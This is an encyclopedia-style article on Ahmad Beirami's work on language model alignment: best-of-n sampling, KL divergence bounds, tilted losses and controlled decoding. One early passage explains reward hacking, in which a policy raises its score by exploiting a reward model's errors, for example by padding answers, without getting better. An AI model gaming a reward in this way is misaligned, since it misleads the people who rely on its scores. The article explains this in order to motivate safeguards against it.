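# Ahmad Beirami on best-of-n alignment and the limits of reward model ensembles

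## Beirami's career and the alignment problem

Ahmad Beirami is an information theorist who worked on the alignment of language models at Google Research and Google DeepMind until 2025. In this work, alignment has the narrow sense of adjusting a trained language model so that its answers become more helpful, safer or more often correct, without ruining its existing abilities. Beirami's best-known results concern best-of-n sampling, one of the simplest alignment methods, in which a model writes n answers to the same prompt, a second model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Beirami and his co-authors worked out how far this procedure moves a model from its starting point and how often its answers win against the original model's. He also helped develop a related method, controlled decoding, and took part in studies of what happens when the scores are wrong.

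### Career and public statements

Beirami earned his doctorate at Georgia Tech, which gave him its Sigma Xi thesis award in 2015. He then held a joint postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard and MIT, where he worked on problems involving both information theory and machine learning. According to his staff profile at Google Research, he moved to industry in 2018. At Electronic Arts, he led research on AI agents that play-test video games. At Meta AI, he worked on digital assistants, including CAIRaoke, which he describes on his personal website as Meta's first assistant able to use tools.

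Beirami then joined Google where, by his own account, he helped double the speed of the Gemini and Gemma models through speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a large one checks it. He also led the launch of two alignment methods, controlled decoding and InfAlign, for Gemini. Outsiders can hardly check these product claims, but the research papers are public.

Beirami left Google DeepMind in 2025 after three years. He had left by early September, since he wrote of corporate work in the past tense in a Bluesky post on 2 September (Beirami, 2025). In June 2026 his profiles still listed his new employer only as "stealth", the usual term for a start-up that has not yet announced what it does.

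Most of his posts concern how people do research. He holds that a senior author must check every claim in a paper and delay submission until the claims are sound, and that anyone without the time or expertise to do this should not sign as senior author. He also criticizes theory papers, writing that many "provable" results come from piling up assumptions, proving something narrow, and then presenting it as broad with the caveats hidden. In October 2025 he discussed reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding what it does), the difficulty of evaluating AI research and the state of peer review on The Information Bottleneck podcast, in the episode *RL with Ahmad Beirami* (2025). In his posts from August to November 2025, he states no view on catastrophic risk from AI or on regulation.

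On 24 September that year, Beirami wrote that the mathematics that language models could do "today" was new enough to publish but not consequential. He made no forecast about later models.

### The alignment problem

A language model writes a response piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from probabilities that it computes from the text so far. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. Researchers therefore treat the model as a probability distribution over responses and call it a policy, written π(y|x). The model before alignment is the reference model, π_ref. It may write fluently and know a great deal, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues observe in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it may still break safety rules or get a mathematics problem wrong.

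To improve on it, developers need to tell good responses from bad ones across millions of responses. People are too slow to judge that many, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, often choices between two answers to the same prompt, and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a score, r(x,y).

The next step is to push the policy towards the highest scores, which goes wrong without a constraint. A policy that maximises only reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring response to each prompt, whatever that does to the rest of its behaviour, and that response need not be a good one. If the human raters tended to prefer longer answers, the reward model may have learned to score length, and the policy can then raise its score by padding. Raising the score by exploiting the reward model's errors, without making the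 response better, is called reward hacking.

Developers therefore penalise drift away from the reference model, and they measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Draw a response from the aligned policy, divide the probability that the aligned policy gave it by the probability that the reference model gave it, take the logarithm, and average over all draws:

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π} [ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

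E stands for the average, and the logarithms are natural. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the aligned policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model rarely produces. If a policy always produces one particular response, and the reference model gives that response a probability of one in ten, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. If the reference model never produces that response, the divergence is infinite.

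Beirami and colleagues want a small KL divergence for the usual reason, which is that a policy close to the reference model largely keeps that model's capabilities. This reasoning is generally sensible, but KL divergence does not measure capability directly. Researchers also average it over prompts, so it can be small even when the policy has changed a lot on a rare kind of prompt.

Reward and drift together make up the KL-regularized objective. For each prompt, find the policy that maximises

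E_{y∼π} [ r(x,y) ] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The number β sets how much reward each extra unit of divergence from the reference model must add to be worthwhile. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the reference model and the less it changes to increase reward.

The problem has an exact solution, which Beirami and colleagues credit to earlier work by Korbak and others:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y) / β )

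In words: take the probability that the reference model gives each response, multiply it by the exponential of the reward divided by β, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes only a few lines. Call the rescaling constant Z(x). Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Put this into the objective and the terms with π_ref cancel, which leaves

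β · log Z(x) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is at most zero, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

A small example shows the effect of β. Suppose the reference model has two possible responses: a poor one with probability 0.9 and reward 0, and a good one with probability 0.1 and reward 1. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives the good response with probability 0.23, and its divergence from the reference model is 0.07. At β = 0.25, the probability rises to 0.86 and the divergence to 1.58. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so a response with zero probability stays at zero under any β, and alignment in this sense changes only how often a model gives responses it could already give.

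The formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write, and there are too many to list. Practical methods therefore approximate the policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples responses from the model, scores them, and updates the model's weights in small steps so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, without a separate reward model.

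Best-of-n sampling draws n responses independently from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the model's weights. With n = 1, this is the same as sampling from the reference model. As n grows, the expected reward rises and so does the drift from the reference model, because the procedure acts as a new policy that favours responses the reference model gives less often. The extra computation happens at inference, when the system has to generate n responses to deliver one.

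Researchers compare such methods by their KL divergence and their expected reward or, often, their win rate. The win rate is how often the aligned policy's response beats the reference model's under a given judge, with ties counting as half. The judge can be a person, another language model or the reward model itself, and a model unchanged by alignment scores 50 per cent. Plotting reward or win rate against divergence at several settings of β or n gives a curve called the reward–KL tradeoff. If one method's curve lies above another's, it achieves a higher reward or win rate at the same divergence. A high win rate alone is weak evidence that a method is better, because a method can raise its win rate by drifting further from the reference model.

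### Exponential tilting, outliers and fairness

The operation inside π* multiplies probabilities by the exponential of a score and rescales them. It is much older than language models. Statisticians call it exponential tilting and use it to simulate rare events, among other things. Information theorists need it when an average is not enough to describe a system, such as when they study the chance that a decoder makes an error. Beirami came to it through information theory. In 2018 he published a paper with Robert Calderbank, Muriel Médard and others that used tilting to study guesswork, the number of guesses it takes to find a secret.

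Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, carried the idea into the training of ordinary machine learning models. Tian Li and Beirami contributed equally, with Maziar Sanjabi and Virginia Smith as co-authors. Training normally means choosing a model's parameters so that the average loss is as small as possible, where the loss measures how badly the model does on one example. An average can look fine while the model fails a minority of examples completely. It can also let a handful of corrupted examples drag the whole model off course. The paper replaces the average over N examples with

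(1/t) · log( (1/N) · Σ exp( t · loss_i ) )

where t, the tilt, is a number that the user picks.

Suppose three examples have losses of 1, 1 and 4, so their mean is 2. With t = 1 the tilted loss is about 3.0, closer to the worst example, and with t = −1 it is about 1.4, closer to the two good ones. The effect on training is larger. Each training step combines the parameter changes that would reduce each example's loss, weighting them in proportion to exp(t · loss). The example with loss 4 has a third of the weight under the plain average, 91 per cent with t = 1, and just over 2 per cent with t = −1. As t approaches zero, the tilted loss approaches the plain average. It approaches the largest loss as t goes to infinity and the smallest as t goes to minus infinity.

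Positive t therefore helps groups on which a model performs badly, but it can raise the average loss. Li and colleagues proved that raising t above zero never increases the largest loss and never decreases the average one. The proof covers generalized linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. For neural networks, the evidence is experimental.

The fairness test with the clearest numbers is in the longer journal version, Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*. It used data from 23 sensors that classify vehicles, and it tested federated learning, in which many devices train one shared model without pooling their data. The standard method averaged 85.3 per cent accuracy, but only 42.1 per cent on the worst tenth of the devices. A tilt of t = 0.1 across devices raised the worst tenth to 70.7 per cent and left the average at 85.3. An earlier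 method built specifically for fair federated learning did about as well, reaching 70.4 per cent on the worst tenth. The gain over standard training is too large to dismiss, but it comes from one small network, in which the worst tenth is only two or three sensors.

A negative t instead reduces the influence of outliers. In one test, the researchers predicted the biological activity of chemical compounds after replacing some of the correct values in the training data with random numbers. With 40 per cent of the data corrupted, ordinary training had an error of 2.83 on clean test data. A tilt of t = −2 reduced the error to 1.10, close to the 1.07 of a model trained only on the clean examples. The method depends on the noise being random. When the researchers added structured or adversarial outliers to synthetic data, the tilted model could fit the outliers and miss the clean points. *Generalization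 and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that Beirami co-wrote, gives bounds for negative t on the gap between the tilted loss on the training data and the true average loss, even where single losses can be arbitrarily large. In the best case it covers, the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training examples.

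The user has to know which sign of t to choose, and the losses alone are not enough to decide. An example with a high loss may come from a group that the model fits poorly, or it may be mislabelled. Li and colleagues warn that a badly chosen t can magnify biased or corrupted data. Where the data have groups, one remedy is to tilt twice, with a negative t within each group to discount bad records and a positive t across groups to protect the small ones. The researchers tested this on HIV-1, a medical dataset, after scrambling 30 per cent of the labels and making one class twenty times rarer than the other. Accuracy on the rare class rose from 24 per cent under ordinary training to 78 per cent.

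Most of Beirami's other fairness research instead penalises unfairness directly. *Rényi Fair Inference* (2020), which he wrote with Sina Baharlouei and others, and *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) both add a penalty that grows with the statistical dependence between a model's predictions and a sensitive attribute such as sex. In the second, keeping the penalty small also limits violations under other common measures of fairness. His publication list at Google Research includes a 2023 workshop paper on systems that combine several classifiers. The obvious corrections for unequal treatment in these systems need computation that grows with the number of groups times the number of labels, but two simple techniques keep it constant.

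The optimal aligned policy uses the same tilt, with reward in place of loss, the reference model's probabilities in place of equal weight on every example, and t = 1/β. The maximum of the KL-regularized objective, β · log Z(x), is also the tilted average of the rewards for the reference model's responses.

The old problem with outliers also arises in alignment. Because 1/β is positive, the tilt favours the highest scores. If two responses have the same score, it multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, even if one earned the score on merit and the other through a fault in the reward model. Someone training a classifier who suspects that the extreme examples are errors can switch to a negative t, but in alignment that would favour the worst answers. The remaining options are to set β higher and give up some of the reward, or to build a reward model with fewer faults to exploit.

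## What best-of-n sampling does to a language model

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, with Beirami as first author, derives an exact formula for the policy that best-of-n sampling creates. It also corrects a KL divergence formula that researchers had used for several years, and sets an upper bound on best-of-n's win rate. The paper appeared as a preprint in January 2024 and at ICML in 2025.

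### The exact distribution

Assuming no two responses to a prompt have the same reward, we can arrange all possible responses from lowest to highest reward along the interval from 0 to 1, giving each a segment whose length is its probability under the reference model. Drawing a response from the reference model is then the same as picking a uniformly random number from the interval and returning the response whose segment contains it. Best-of-n picks n numbers and returns the response whose segment contains the largest, because responses further right have higher rewards.

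All n numbers fall below a point τ with probability τⁿ, so this is the distribution of the largest. Let F(y) be the right end of the stretch for response y, which is the probability that the reference model produces something scoring no higher than y. Let F⁻(y) be the left end. The probability that best-of-n returns y is

π⁽ⁿ⁾(y|x) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the rewards, so doubling every reward doesn't affect which response it selects, though it would change the exponentially tilted policy that solves the KL-regularized objective.

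### How far the model moves

The largest of n uniform numbers has density n·vⁿ⁻¹ at the point v. Its KL divergence from a single uniform number is

∫₀¹ n·vⁿ⁻¹ · log( n·vⁿ⁻¹ ) dv = log n − (n−1)/n

Earlier papers treated this as the exact divergence between best-of-n and the reference model. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) lists several of them, including OpenAI's 2020 work on summarization and its 2023 study of reward model overoptimization.

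The formula is right for the random numbers, but a user sees responses, and many numbers lead to the same response. Merging outcomes in this way can only lower a KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues prove it one stretch at a time. On a stretch from a to b, the integral exceeds the response's true contribution by (bⁿ − aⁿ) times another KL divergence, the one between the largest number's distribution within the stretch and a uniform distribution there. That divergence is never negative, so no response contributes more than the integral over its own stretch. Adding up the stretches gives

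D_KL(π⁽ⁿ⁾ ‖ π_ref) ≤ log n − (n−1)/n

Mroueh proved the same bound in a different way that also allows for ties in reward, and showed that it is exact when rewards vary continuously. A language model's responses are discrete, so for n above 1 the formula's value is always at least slightly larger than the actual divergence.

The paper's simplest example is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. With n = 4, best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all four draws produce it, which has probability 1/16. The divergence is therefore (15/16)·log(15/8) + (1/16)·log(1/8), or about 0.46, while the formula gives 0.64. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns the better answer and the divergence levels off at log 2, but the formula's value keeps growing.

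| n | KL by the formula | True KL, coin | Win rate bound n/(n+1) | True win rate, coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

The formula's error depends on how often the n draws repeat each other. Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability that two independent draws from the reference model are identical. This bound is four times the expected number of matching pairs among the n draws. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, so the formula is accurate whenever n²δ is much less than 1. With δ at one in a million and n = 100, the error is below 0.02. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the formula stayed close in the authors' tests on models with L equally likely responses as long as n was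 much smaller than L.

Long, open-ended answers easily meet the condition because a model rarely writes the same essay twice, but short factual answers often do not. If the highest-reward response has probability ε under the reference model, the true divergence cannot exceed log(1/ε), so the formula's error grows without limit as n increases. The error can be large even when the best response is rare. In one of the paper's constructed examples, the model has five possible responses. The best has probability 0.0001, and the other four are equally likely. At n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9, but the true divergence is about 1.8 because best-of-n usually returns the second-best response.

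The authors therefore propose an estimator. Run best-of-n once, take the winning response, and let ε now be the probability that the reference model gives it. The estimate is

(1−ε)ⁿ · [ log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n ] + [ 1 − (1−ε)ⁿ ] · log( [ 1 − (1−ε)ⁿ ] / ε )

The estimate treats the winning response as the best possible one. Its second term computes that response's contribution exactly, and its first term applies the integral to everything below it. When nε is tiny, the estimate matches the old formula, and when nε is large, it approaches log(1/ε). For the coin at n = 4, it gives 0.50, closer to the true 0.46 than the formula's 0.64. It takes almost no extra compute, because the reference model computes the probability of a response while writing it. A single estimate can be noisy, especially if a rare, high-reward response turns up in only some runs. Beirami and his coauthors proved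 that the estimate never exceeds the formula. They only conjectured that its average never falls below the true divergence, which would make it a safe measure of drift.

They also tried the estimator on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model. The four prompts included "What is the capital of France?" and a request for three tips for staying healthy. The reward was the reference model's own log-probability for the response. On the two prompts where the model tends to repeat itself, the formula was already loose at about n = 20, while the estimator stayed close to a tighter upper bound that uses the probability of the best response. They call these prompts cherry-picked, and the reward also favours their case because it makes the best response the most likely one. But they saw similar trends when they rewarded short answers instead. The tests show that the formula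 can fail on a real model at ordinary values of n, but they don't measure how often it does.

### Win rate and the calibrated reward

Beirami and colleagues also prove that best-of-n, judged by the same reward that selects its answers, wins against the reference model at most n/(n+1) of the time. Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference model, and its opponent is one more response from the same model. Each of these n + 1 responses is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(n+1) if there are no ties. Identical responses produce ties, which lower the win rate of best-of-n. For the coin at n = 4, the true win rate is 0.72 and the bound is 0.80. If no response has probability above δ, the win rate falls below the bound by at most (n−1)δ/2. As n grows, this gap approaches half the probability of the best response, so the coin's win rate approaches 0.75.

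The proof uses what the authors call the calibrated reward,

C(x,y) = ( F(y) + F⁻(y) ) / 2

The calibrated reward of a response y is the probability that it beats a random response from the reference model, with ties counted as half. A response at the 90th percentile of the reference model's output has a calibrated reward of about 0.9, whatever its raw score. The win rate of any policy against the reference model, not only best-of-n, is the average calibrated reward of its responses. Someone who wants a high win rate at a low KL divergence can therefore replace the raw reward with the calibrated one and solve the usual KL-regularized problem. Several training methods use this transformation, including InfAlign, which Beirami co-wrote, and methods that train a model to imitate its own best-of-n answers.

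The error in the KL formula made best-of-n look worse than it was. Researchers who plotted win rate or reward against divergence used the formula to compute the divergence, so they placed every best-of-n point too far to the right. In the coin example with n = 100, they would have plotted a win rate of 0.75 at a divergence of 3.6, when the true divergence is 0.69. The affected papers include the controlled decoding paper, on which Beirami was the last author. The correction is negligible for long responses, so those comparisons understated best-of-n only slightly.

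The paper's second conjecture is that no reference model gives best-of-n a better tradeoff between win rate and divergence than it has when repeats are so rare that both bounds are nearly exact. In that case, the win rate is about n/(n+1) and the divergence is about log n − (n−1)/n, which together trace a curve as n varies. The coin is consistent with the conjecture, since the curve reaches a win rate of 0.75 at a divergence of only 0.43. Neither of the paper's conjectures seems to have been proved or refuted since.

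### Why best-of-n is nearly optimal

Best-of-n comes close to solving the KL-regularized objective, although it was not designed to. For win rate, a short calculation shows why. If repeats are rare, best-of-n multiplies the reference model's probability for a response by n·F(y)ⁿ⁻¹. The optimal policy for win rate multiplies it by a constant times exp(F(y)/β). The log of the first factor varies with F as (n−1)·log F, and log F is close to F − 1 for the high-ranked responses that best-of-n mostly returns. The two policies therefore nearly agree when 1/β is close to n. Best-of-4 wins 80 per cent of the time, and no policy with the same divergence can win more than 80.4 per cent. At n = 100, the difference is less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

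Expected reward is harder to analyse, because the optimal policy responds to the size of each reward and best-of-n only to the ranking. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Joy Qiping Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024), on which Beirami was the last author, shows that the two still converge under two strong assumptions. The model is memoryless, meaning it draws each of the m tokens (pieces of text) in a response independently from the same distribution. The reward is additive, meaning each token has a fixed score and the response's reward is the sum of those scores. The paper allows a KL divergence of δ per token, where δ no longer stands for the probability bound above, and sets n = exp(mδ).

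Under these assumptions, only the frequencies of the tokens in a response matter, because they determine both its probability and its reward. The reference model produces a given set of frequencies in a response of m tokens with probability roughly exp(−m·D), where D is the KL divergence of those frequencies from the model's usual ones. A sample of exp(mδ) responses will therefore almost certainly include the sets of frequencies with D below δ and none with D above δ. Choosing the response with the highest reward selects the best of these sets. The optimal policy concentrates on the same frequencies, so in the limit of long responses both policies achieve the same reward per token.

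Policies with equal rewards can still differ, so the proof uses the KL-regularized objective, which falls short of its maximum by β times a policy's divergence from the optimal one. A policy that stays within the KL budget and misses the optimal reward by a small amount e therefore has a divergence of at most e/β from the optimal policy. This gives the main theorem, that the divergence between best-of-n and the optimal policy, divided by m, goes to zero.

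The division by m makes the theorem weaker than it may sound, because the total divergence can still grow as long as it grows more slowly than the response. The required n is also impractical. Allowing a divergence from the original model of 0.1 per token over 100 tokens requires an n of about 22,000, and this number grows exponentially with length. With n = 1,000 and responses of 500 tokens, the allowed divergence is only 0.014 per token. The numerical checks are closer to practice. With randomly chosen models and rewards over more than 1,000 possible outcomes, the divergence between best-of-n and the optimal policy never exceeded 0.01 for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5.

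Balasundaram and Rameshwar (October 2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, removed the assumption that tokens are independent. In their model, the next token can depend on a fixed number of previous ones, and the reward is a sum of scores for neighbouring contexts. They prove the same convergence, again divided by m and with n = exp(mδ). This setting is closer to actual language models, though many rewards, such as whether a proof is correct, do not break down into local scores.

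They also consider a single draw, without long responses. If rewards are continuous, the two policies then coincide exactly only when the reference model's probability of scoring at most l is exp( (l − b) / (β(n−1)) ) for every l up to a maximum reward b. In a discrete version with d equally likely responses, the divergence between the policies shrinks in proportion to 1/d².

Yang and colleagues proved that under the optimal policy, the probability of an unusually high or low reward per token shrinks like exp(−m·J), where the rate J depends on how unusual the reward is. They also conjectured that best-of-n has the same rates. Balasundaram and Rameshwar do not mention this conjecture, but a bound in their proof appears to refute it as worded. Best-of-n returns an unusually low reward only if all exp(mδ) draws are poor, which has probability at most about exp(−exp(mγ)) for some positive γ.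 This shrinks far faster than exp(−m·J) for any fixed J. The optimal policy draws only one response, so a single poor draw is enough. The two methods agree on typical rewards, but best-of-n is much less likely to return an unusually low one.

With a small change, best-of-n converges to the optimal policy even when responses are short. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β), instead of always taking the best. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, when rewards are bounded, its divergence from the optimal policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n and its expected reward approaches the optimum at the same rate. For the earlier example of a model that gives its good response one time in ten, setting β = 0.25 and n = 100 guarantees an expected reward within about 7 per cent of the optimum. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized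 Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) gives an estimator of soft best-of-n's divergence from the reference model. The estimator uses the selection probabilities of the n candidates, and its expected value is never below the true divergence.

All these results measure success by the same reward used to select the output. In practice, how well best-of-n works depends critically on the quality of the reward model, as Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) point out in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, which Beirami co-wrote.

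### A limit on reward gains

Experiments had found that reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, both for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning. Mroueh, whose paper later gained Apoorva Nitsure as a co-author, showed that this is a ceiling for every policy. If the rewards of the reference model's responses have sub-Gaussian tails with parameter σ, then

reward gain ≤ √( 2σ² · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) )

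The tail condition roughly means that rewards far from the average are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, the average of exp(λ(r − r̄)) under the reference model is at most exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ, where r is the reward and r̄ is its average.

The bound follows from the KL-regularized objective, whose maximum is β·log Z. With rewards measured relative to their average, the gain minus β times the divergence is therefore at most β·log Z, which is at most σ²/(2β) under the tail condition. This holds for every β, and choosing the β that gives the tightest bound produces the square root.

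For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-100 raises the average reward by about 2.5, with a divergence of 3.6. The most any method could gain at that divergence is 2.7, so a better algorithm could add only about 0.2. Doubling that maximum gain would require four times the divergence.

Mroueh and Nitsure derive the ceiling from the tail condition, which a reward model may not satisfy. Most reward models end in a layer whose output has no upper limit, so a developer has to sample rewards to check their tails. If rewards instead follow an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, best-of-100 gains about 4.2, well above the ceiling of 2.7. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) develops bounds for rewards with heavier tails than the condition allows.

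## Controlled decoding and best-of-n as a standard of comparison

Best-of-n scores only finished responses, so a system has to generate n complete answers and discard all but one. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) made the choice partway through the response instead. Sidharth Mudgal and Jong Lee were equal first authors, and Beirami was the last author and one of three corresponding authors. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2023 and at ICML in 2024.

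### Scoring an unfinished response

Controlled decoding leaves the reference model's weights unchanged and adds a second model, the prefix scorer, which predicts the finished response's reward from a partly written response. The prefix scorer should learn the value V of the partial response, which is the average reward over all the ways the reference model might finish it. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and the reference model would reach a correct answer from this point 60 per cent of the time, V is 0.6.

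With values in hand, the KL-regularized objective applies to one token at a time. The policy should pick next tokens with a high expected value, minus β times the divergence between its next-token probabilities and the reference model's. The solution is again an exponential tilt:

π(z | x, y₁…y_t) ∝ π_ref(z | x, y₁…y_t) · exp( V(x, y₁…y_t, z) / β )

Suppose two possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 under the reference model, their values are 0 and 1, and β = 1. The tilt leaves the first at 0.7 and multiplies the second by e, which gives 0.82. After rescaling to sum to 1, the probabilities are 0.46 and 0.54.

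The tokenwise method solves a slightly different problem from the one for whole responses. It uses the reward expected if the reference model writes the rest of the response, although the tilted policy will write it. For example, suppose β = 0.25 and, after a certain token, the reference model earns a reward of 1 half the time and 0 the other half. The token's value is 0.5, so the tokenwise method multiplies its probability by exp(2), or about 7.4. The exact solution for whole responses multiplies it by the average of exp(4) and exp(0), about 28, because the policy can still favour the good endings when it chooses later tokens. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation is more restrictive, but they still evaluate it on whole responses.

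They train the prefix scorer in two ways. CD-FUDGE adapts an earlier method, FUDGE. The reference model writes a complete response, the reward model scores it, and the scorer learns to predict that final reward from every prefix of the response. The final rewards for a prefix average out to its value, so with enough data the scorer learns the right quantity. They prove convergence under regularity conditions. But the individual targets are noisy, and for the prefix with a value of 0.6, each one is either 0 or 1.

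CD-Q instead uses the Bellman identity from reinforcement learning, which says that the value of a prefix equals the average value of the prefixes one token longer, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. At the end of the response, the value is the reward. CD-Q therefore trains the scorer to match its own average prediction one token ahead. Averaging smooths the targets. The training responses can come from any source, though training needs the reference model's next-token probabilities. But errors in the scorer's later predictions carry over into its earlier ones. The abstract describes controlled decoding as "provably sampling from a solution to the RL objective", which holds only if the scorer has learned the exact values.

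### Choosing block by block

The prefix scorer can also rank longer pieces of text. In blockwise best-of-n, the reference model generates n candidate continuations of M tokens each, the system keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and the process repeats from there until the response ends. If one block covers the whole response, this is ordinary best-of-n with the prefix scorer ranking the candidates.

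For the same n, the two methods generate the same amount of text. But a user can start reading a blockwise response after M tokens, whereas best-of-n shows nothing until all n responses are complete. Blockwise selection also gets more out of a small n, because it chooses repeatedly. The KL bound for best-of-n applies to each block, so the bound for the response is

(number of blocks) · [ log n − (n−1)/n ]

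With six candidates for each of three blocks, the bound is 3 × 0.96, or about 2.9. Best-of-50 has the same bound but generates 50 responses' worth of text instead of six.

However, the bound on divergence grows with the length of the response. A 500-token response in blocks of 32 tokens has 16 blocks, and with six candidates per block the bound is 15. Mudgal and colleagues compared methods only at divergences below 10, because earlier work had found clear overfitting to the reward model beyond that. Shorter blocks also gave a worse tradeoff between win rate and divergence in their tests. They did not try blocks above 32 tokens, where the savings over best-of-n would disappear.

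### The PaLM 2 experiments

The experiments, now mainly of historical interest, used the smallest version of PaLM 2, Google's 2023 model family, as both the reference model and the starting point for the scorer. They compared controlled decoding with best-of-n and three methods that change the model's weights: PPO, DPO and a DPO variant called identity preference optimization (IPO).

The first test rewarded long replies in Reddit conversations. Length is not a useful goal on its own, but the test used it because it can be measured exactly, which left no reward model errors to exploit. Blockwise CD-Q with six candidates reached about the same length and divergence as best-of-50, and both did better than all three trained methods. Blockwise CD-FUDGE did much worse. When both scorers were used to predict the length of finished responses, CD-FUDGE's predictions were far noisier, which the paper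 suggests may be why it did worse.

On harder goals, blockwise decoding fell behind best-of-n but still beat the trained methods. For helpfulness and harmlessness, a larger PaLM 2 model judged the responses against the reference model's. Blockwise decoding clearly beat PPO and IPO, while tokenwise decoding offered little improvement over them. In summarizing Reddit posts, blockwise CD-Q beat IPO, the only trained method in that test.

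The scorers were weak. On held-out pairs of responses that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, CD-Q agreed with the human choice 63.1 per cent of the time and CD-FUDGE 62.9 per cent. The reward model used to train them agreed 70.9 per cent of the time, and guessing would agree 50 per cent of the time. These pairs contain finished responses, which should be easier to score than fragments. The authors blame noisy training data and say that good accuracy on this test is necessary for relying on a scorer, but not sufficient.

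The strongest practical argument for the method is that the scorer is separate from the language model. Mudgal and colleagues trained scorers with the smallest PaLM 2 model and attached them to two larger ones without retraining. Blockwise CD-Q then matched best-of-n on both length and helpfulness, although it had fallen short on helpfulness with the smallest model. It also worked on a model already trained with DPO, where eight candidates were enough to match the result of 32 on the plain model. Developers can also combine several scorers when they run the model. Selecting for helpfulness alone made replies longer, and subtracting a length score brought them back to normal length but lowered the win rate somewhat.

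Beirami says on his website that he launched a version for Gemini, but he gives no measurements for it there. The published evidence comes from small models and automated judges, and according to the paper, alignment techniques behaved inconsistently on safety.

### Best-of-n as the baseline

In his talks and papers, Beirami treats best-of-n as the baseline for other alignment methods. In the abstract of his talk *Language Model Alignment*, Beirami (2024) called it a "simple baseline" and its performance "remarkable", since its reward–KL tradeoff matches or beats those of more sophisticated methods. Beirami and colleagues also concluded that an n below 1,000 is enough for very good tradeoffs. In September 2025, Beirami posted the concluding slide of a talk on reinforcement learning and alignment from more than a year earlier and wrote that it still held true, so he does not seem to have changed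 his mind.

The theory gives him unusually strong support. Best-of-n is so close to optimal for win rate that, under the same reward, it is nearly an upper bound as well as a baseline. If a trained model appears to beat it by a wide margin at equal divergence, the most likely explanation is an error in measuring the divergence or the use of a different judge. A trained model that falls well below it has diverged from the base model partly in ways that don't improve its win rate.

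But KL divergence doesn't measure how much compute a method needs. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models*, say that comparing best-of-n with trained models is not fully fair, because best-of-n draws n samples for every answer and a trained model draws one. The main computation for a trained model happens once, during training, while best-of-50 multiplies the compute for generation by 50 for every user. A trained model can therefore do worse than best-of-n on the reward–KL curve and still be the sensible choice for a product.

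With rewind-and-repeat, the number of draws can be much larger than the divergence from the reference model. The method draws a response, checks its reward, and starts again if the reward is below a threshold. Suppose the threshold accepts a fraction p of the reference model's responses, and duplicate responses and tied rewards are rare. The method then needs 1/p draws on average, its win rate is 1 − p/2, and its divergence is log(1/p).

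| Win rate | Method | Average draws | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.64 |
| 80% | Rewind-and-repeat, p = 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 99% | Best-of-99 | 99 | 3.61 |
| 99% | Rewind-and-repeat, p = 0.02 | 50 | 3.91 |

For high win rates, rewind-and-repeat needs about half as many draws, because it can stop as soon as it has an acceptable response. But it diverges more from the reference model, because it treats every response above the threshold alike and rules out everything below, whereas the optimal policy changes probabilities gradually. The threshold also has to suit the prompt, because the reference model may almost never reach it on a hard one.

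### Training for the procedure that follows

Ordinary alignment training improves a typical single response, which is the wrong objective if a developer plans to use best-of-n, because the user will see the best of several. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), with Beirami as last author, instead train the model to win when the best of its n responses is compared with the best of n from the reference model.

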